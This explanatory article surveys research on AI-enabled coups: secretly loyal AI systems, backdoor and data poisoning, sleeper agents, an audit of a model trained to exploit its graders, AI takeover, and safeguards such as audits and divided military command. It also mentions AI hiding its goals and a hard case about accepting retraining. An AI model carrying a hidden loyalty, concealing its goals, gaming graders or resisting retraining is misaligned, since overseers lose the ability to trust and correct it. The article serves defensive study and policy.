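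Davidson thinks some of the conditions for a coup are fairly likely, such as very few companies having superintelligent AI and executives wanting somewhat more power. He is less sure that anyone would take a step as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would then work. As an illustration, he gave two such steps a 40% chance each, or 16% combined. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government.

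Davidson considers AI-enabled coups the second most important danger of advanced AI, after AI takeover. He thinks additional work on coups is worth more than additional work on takeover because far fewer people work on coups. He also ranks coups above terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons, though he hadn't studied the comparison in depth. His reasons are that many more people want power than want to kill everyone, that some of those who want power will control advanced AI by default, and that nearly everyone in power has reason to support defences against people who want to kill everyone.

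*Paths to extreme power concentration* by nonplus (2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives a higher figure for a different outcome. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The estimate covers the whole world, including autocracies that overtake the democracies in AI, so the two figures are not directly comparable. It too rests largely on intuition, with wide ranges.

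Heads of government are involved in most of these scenarios. The two most likely are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democracies in AI and that an elected leader allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, because their own government could notice a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

Cotra takes the threat from a single company very seriously. She thinks that in an intelligence explosion, the leading company's AI could become too powerful for any rival's AI or ordinary institution to defend against. The police and army would then have to depend on that company for protection. She writes that if the company's AI were loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents.

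Cotra and nonplus could both be right about governments' present power, but a government would have to use that power before it came to depend on the company. A very fast intelligence explosion would leave it less time to do so. The writer Linch, commenting on Cotra's post, considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch could control model releases and decide whom the AI obeys. This would protect the government from the company but make an executive coup easier.

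### Objections to the threat model

Filan objected that a company that managed to create a secretly loyal AI would know that AI can hide its real goals, so it should worry that the AI was secretly pursuing goals of its own. Even a chief executive who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would be taking a 5% risk of helping it take over. Filan doubted that people with comfortable lives would take that risk.

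Davidson was not convinced. He argued that a company might have tests that its AI could not deceive without special training. He expects AI to be able to hide a loyalty people deliberately gave it well before it can work out by itself how to hide its own goals. He also argued that a company already willing to release a model might see little extra danger in making it loyal. But he agreed with Filan that plotters would want to spread their AI through the military faster than they otherwise would, and that a company that seriously feared misalignment might therefore hold back.

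Solving alignment would not remove the threat, because a would-be dictator also wants AI that does as it is told. If the dictator wrongly believed the AI was aligned, the coup could still succeed and the AI could take power later. The difference between a human takeover and an AI takeover matters for prevention, because a test for hidden AI goals would find nothing wrong with an AI army that openly and reliably obeyed the president. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post on extreme power concentration, mentions a complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, which would make the two hard to tell apart at the time. Another complaint is that the difference hardly matters, since most of the future's value would be lost either way.

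Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a broader challenge in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control without any coordinated attempt to seize power. They agree with Davidson that institutions serve people partly because they need people's participation. But in their account, ordinary competition removes that need. Companies that replace workers with better-performing AI outcompete those that don't. They then use their growing wealth to influence governments and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people. States funded mainly by taxes on AI profits have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer need.

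Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors on the coups report, argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could also gain control over global political and economic decisions gradually, without a deliberate power grab such as a military coup. Most of a country's citizens could lose their influence as governments and employers stopped needing them, even if the country kept its elections and no one in its army or AI companies was plotting to seize power.

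## Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Coups have always needed many people's help, and the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose would preserve that need even after AI can do those people's work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sorts the safeguards into three classes. Rules for legitimate use would stop leaders from building AI workforces that openly obey them alone. Technical measures would enforce the rules and help auditors find secret loyalties. Spreading information, decisions and access among several bodies would stop a few people from keeping the most powerful AI to themselves. The safeguards must be ready by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and that time could come suddenly if AI research speeds up.

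### Rules for legitimate use

Laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, while a company can adopt an internal policy quickly and drop it just as quickly. Davidson and his co-authors see two especially practical places for rules. One is the model spec, a document that says how a developer's AI should behave and that the developer uses in training. The other is the contract between an AI company and a government, which can limit what officials do with the AI and also oblige the company to take precautions. They are unsure which rules would work best, but recommend these as a start:

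| Rule | Route it blocks |
|---|---|
| AI follows the law and refuses to help break it | All routes |
| No one person commands enough military AI for a coup | A flawed command structure |
| AI refuses to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty | Secret loyalties in military AI |
| Several independent AI projects supply military AI | Secret loyalties in military AI |
| Defenders of critical systems get powerful cyber capabilities first | Hacking of military AI |
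| Government bodies closely oversee AI weapons research | A secretly built force |
| Many people can use AI for strategy and general intellectual work | All routes |
| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | Backsliding and conventional coups |

Some steps towards a coup may be legal, so obeying the law is not enough. For example, a separate rule should forbid inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, since doing so might not break any law.

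Armed forces could divide command over military AI in two ways. They could keep the existing hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command the whole force only through human subordinates. Or they could let large groups of weapons act together but require several people to approve each order, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. More speculatively, Davidson and his co-authors suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with a domestic uprising.

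Buying weapons from several manufacturers does little good if they all use one company's AI to design and pilot them, so the AI must come from different projects too. The weapons should also have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. Similar rules should cover civilian robots that someone could quickly convert into an army, and factories that could build one.

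The ban on partisan use would limit government AI to the official purposes of the institution it works for. A tax office's AI could choose which returns to audit, for instance, but not single out the president's opponents. Inside a company, AI would refuse to help executives escape oversight by their board or shareholders.

### Guardrails, audits and security

Developers already monitor how people use their models and train the models to refuse harmful requests. Forethought recommends extending both practices to coups and having several independent groups search for cases where a model would still help with one. But many of a plotter's requests would look innocent one at a time. A request for help with lobbying could be legal, and a request to find a software flaw could come from a defender who needs to patch it. Companies should therefore keep logs and review them for patterns across many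 sessions, taking each user's job into account.

This is especially difficult in AI research, where a simple ban on building models with hidden objectives would stop useful work. Researchers who study audits have to build such models on purpose. A company could instead allow the work, log it and later check it against the researcher's official duties, or it could require several people to approve it in advance. Projects that use a lot of computing power need stricter checks because they could produce the loyalties that are hardest to detect.

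A developer could also train a model to pass every test of its behaviour while keeping a secret loyalty. Alignment audits look for such hidden objectives. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of audit at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, then asked four teams that did not know its objective to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

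That result supports giving auditors deep access. Davidson and his co-authors also want auditors to see the training code and a record of every change to it. They prefer outside auditors, who have fewer conflicts of interest. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its own staff could run the deeper audit while the outsiders run a more limited one.

A real plotter might be much harder to catch, because an insider could know the auditors' methods and prepare the model for them. In his 2025 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Davidson said that research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until some condition is met, had mostly aimed to illustrate accidental misalignment. He wants researchers to vary what attackers and defenders can see and change until they know the conditions under which defenders reliably win. Developers could then arrange their training to meet those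 conditions. He said very few people worked on this.

He returned to the problem in January 2026 with a rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. It considers which machine learning research could stop attackers from corrupting training data to give an AI system a secret loyalty. The attacker might be a foreign power, an employee, a misaligned AI system or a combination of these. Davidson believes such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI R&D.

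Simpler forms of data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed, according to UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which describes a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The study concerned backdoors, in which a specific phrase makes a model perform badly or do something forbidden. A loyalty that guides an AI system's plans across many situations would have to be far more sophisticated. The finding is therefore a reason to protect training data, but it does not show that anyone could create such a loyalty.

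If two companies build their AI separately, each company's AI could audit the other's. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's system might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to compromise both systems.

Security at AI companies often focuses on preventing model theft. Preventing secret loyalties also requires protecting models from unauthorised changes, and Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat. Under its proposals, several people would have to approve any use of a model without guardrails, and a company might avoid training such models. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Several people would review all the code. After training, the company would store a digital fingerprint of the model in several safe places, so that a mismatch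 would reveal later tampering. The fingerprint could not reveal a loyalty that someone inserted during training, so the company would still need audits.

Fine-tuning remains a weak point. Technical staff often give models this extra training during ordinary research, and it can produce a model that violates the original spec. Davidson and his co-authors say preventing this needs more research. They also recommend that a designated team try to defeat the whole system under realistic conditions, both by getting access to a model without guardrails and by inserting a secret loyalty.

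### Sharing information and access

Outsiders cannot object to a dangerous model if they don't know it exists. Forethought wants AI companies to disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally, along with the model specs, the safeguards, and who is using how much computing power for what. When publishing this information would be dangerous, companies should still share it with many employees, government officials, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as the AI Security Institute. Auditors would check the disclosures for accuracy. AI systems could alert independent parties when someone asked for help with a coup, and whistleblower protections would cover human staff.

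People who learn of a danger also need the power to act. Companies could have strong independent boards, and contracts could let either a company or the government veto a dangerous deployment. Countries could make agreements like the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use atomic weapons against third parties without the other's consent.

Sharing the AI itself involves a trade-off. If only one person can use a dangerous capability, the risk of a coup is very high, but if everyone can use it, terrorists and hostile states can too. Withholding it from everyone works only if nobody can get around the guardrails. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend different treatment for different capabilities:

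- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, but few people should have them.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to those securing critical systems, under close monitoring, and then to others.
- Employees and auditors should share AI R&D capabilities, so that no small group can create loyalties the rest cannot detect.
- Most strategic capabilities should go to the public. If that would be too dangerous, board members, auditors, all political parties and some foreign governments should still have them.

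Equal access to a model may not mean equal power, because a group with far more computing power to run it can still get much better results.

These recommendations weigh against merging the leading AI companies into one national project. With only one leading project, nobody outside it would understand secret loyalties well enough to check its AI for them, and any AI it used to audit itself might be disloyal too. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The government and army would also depend on a single supplier.

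But centralisation could reduce racing between companies and make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. On AXRP, Davidson said that a carefully designed central project might be safer than the arrangements of 2025, which placed few limits on AI companies or on what the president could demand from them. He thought several regulated projects would be better still. If a government centralises, the report recommends that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several organisations be allowed to sell access to its AI.

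### Could a leader remove the safeguards?

A president or chief executive who wanted absolute power could try to abolish these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors accept this but think the safeguards would still help. A government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and people who would lose influence have reason to defend measures that give them a say. A leader would also find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that barely slows anyone's work.

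They also argue that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, who would act if an easy chance came up but would not work for years to create one. And since nobody knows who will end up with the most powerful AI, even powerful people have reason to agree in advance that no small group should be able to seize control.

The argument about contracts is weaker when a government and a company are allied, because they could change their contract together. Stefan Torges's *Paths to extreme power concentration* lists an alliance between an elected leader and a top AI company as one of the two most likely routes to that outcome. Legislators, courts, employees or rival companies would have to stop the allies, and could do so only if they knew about the contract change and still had some power over the outcome. The argument about opportunists is limited because nobody knows how many would-be usurpers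 are opportunists, but a safeguard that stops only some usurpers still reduces the risk.

Davidson also puts some hope in the people who build AI. On AXRP, he encouraged them to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to insist on evidence that nobody could secretly change their company's models. He was wary of employees secretly training a model to refuse to help with coups, because that is so similar to inserting a secret loyalty. He suggested pitching the safeguards to companies as "system integrity", a guarantee that a product does what its maker says. A government that knew secret loyalties were possible would want that guarantee before it put a company's AI in its army.

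*Single points of failure in military AI command*, which Torges also published with Forethought, in October 2026, compares the problem with control of nuclear weapons. Officers and soldiers usually obey, but they can question a strange order, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Automation removes these checks one layer at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly under the direction of a single crewed aircraft, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused.

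The more people a coup needs, the less likely it is that all of them will go along. Suppose a coup needs the help of ten officers, and each has an 80% chance of going along, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten go along is about 11%. If automation reduces the number needed to two, the chance rises to 64%. Real officers watch one another, as Singh's account of military coups emphasises, so ten officers would provide less protection than this calculation suggests.

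Torges describes three kinds of protection that nuclear states have developed:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which the military can check with cryptography.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one compromised person or system can reach.
- **Soundness of command** checks the orders themselves, for example by requiring two people to approve them or by letting subordinates refuse illegal ones.

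Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, since both protect their control from hackers and faulty AI. They often resist the third because it limits their own power, and it usually requires their agreement. Authentication would not prevent an executive coup, because the orders genuinely come from the lawful commander, so the third safeguard matters most in that case.

### Legal rules in a constitutional crisis

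Even if everyone agreed that military AI should obey the law, someone would have to decide what the law required. Filan objected on AXRP that a country can follow its laws too rigidly; the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson replied that he had expected sensible legal rules to leave enough room for change, but conceded that a simple version might lock in too much. He pointed out that a government that automates its army settles in advance which side the army will take in a crisis, even if nobody thinks about it.

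*AI-Enabled Coups* considers three ways AI could handle unclear rules. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, those people could have hidden intentions. If it follows the rulings of a committee or court, the members could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it might act on an unforeseen loophole. Davidson and his co-authors consider a variant of the second approach more promising, in which AI predicts what the committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith. Their firmest advice is to test rules and models on a huge number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before relying on them.

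Davidson set out several such cases in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* in October 2026. In one, a general commands an army corps of drones and robots through an AI system. The general claims that foreign agents have compromised the government and orders the corps to seize the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. A developer could train this AI, unlike a gun, to judge whether the order was legitimate.

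In the next version, the general has a legal opinion from the Justice Department office whose views bind the executive branch. The opinion is authentic, but the AI finds its reasoning unsound. The AI does not know that the office's new head is the general's associate. Obeying may help a coup that the Supreme Court would later find illegal, but refusing would put the AI's legal judgement above that of an official human authority.

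In another case, command of a fully automated army is divided among thousands of officers. An AI system receives a lawful, verified order to connect the whole force to a single terminal. Nobody has shown any bad intent, but anyone who held the terminal, including a thief, could then stage a coup. The rules that Davidson and his co-authors proposed in 2025 include obeying the law and keeping military command divided, and the AI cannot follow both here.

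The paper also covers cases where an AI must choose between accepting retraining and preventing harm, and cases where its chain of command is too slow or unclear. It deliberately offers no solutions. A commenter on the newsletter version added that even if a model behaved well in every ordinary case, people might still not know how it would act if the legal authorities were corrupt. Simulated crises could provide some evidence, but a model might behave differently in a real one.

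### AI character and the rules in force

Questions like these led Davidson to study what he and William MacAskill call AI character, which includes how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic AI systems are and in what circumstances. In *The importance of AI character* (March 2026), they argue that AI character will have a large effect on society, and that working out what characters AI should have is among the most valuable things people can do. They answer the objection that outside pressures will largely determine how AI behaves by arguing that those pressures leave developers a good deal of freedom, that some easy changes would bring large benefits, and that early choices may persist. Davidson then wrote a piece with MacAskill arguing that AI should sometimes take the initiative in helping society, and another on how AI should advise people on important decisions.

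Some developers have written rules against seizures of power. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 prohibits the model from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is close to Davidson's argument about why rulers need other people. But the constitution covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's model spec rules out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes, which is a less direct safeguard against coups.

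These documents are policies that the companies can change. Outsiders also cannot tell from them how reliably the models would refuse in a real crisis. Government testing could help them find out, but the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced AI, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*. The public therefore cannot check whether the framework covers secret loyalties or help with a coup.
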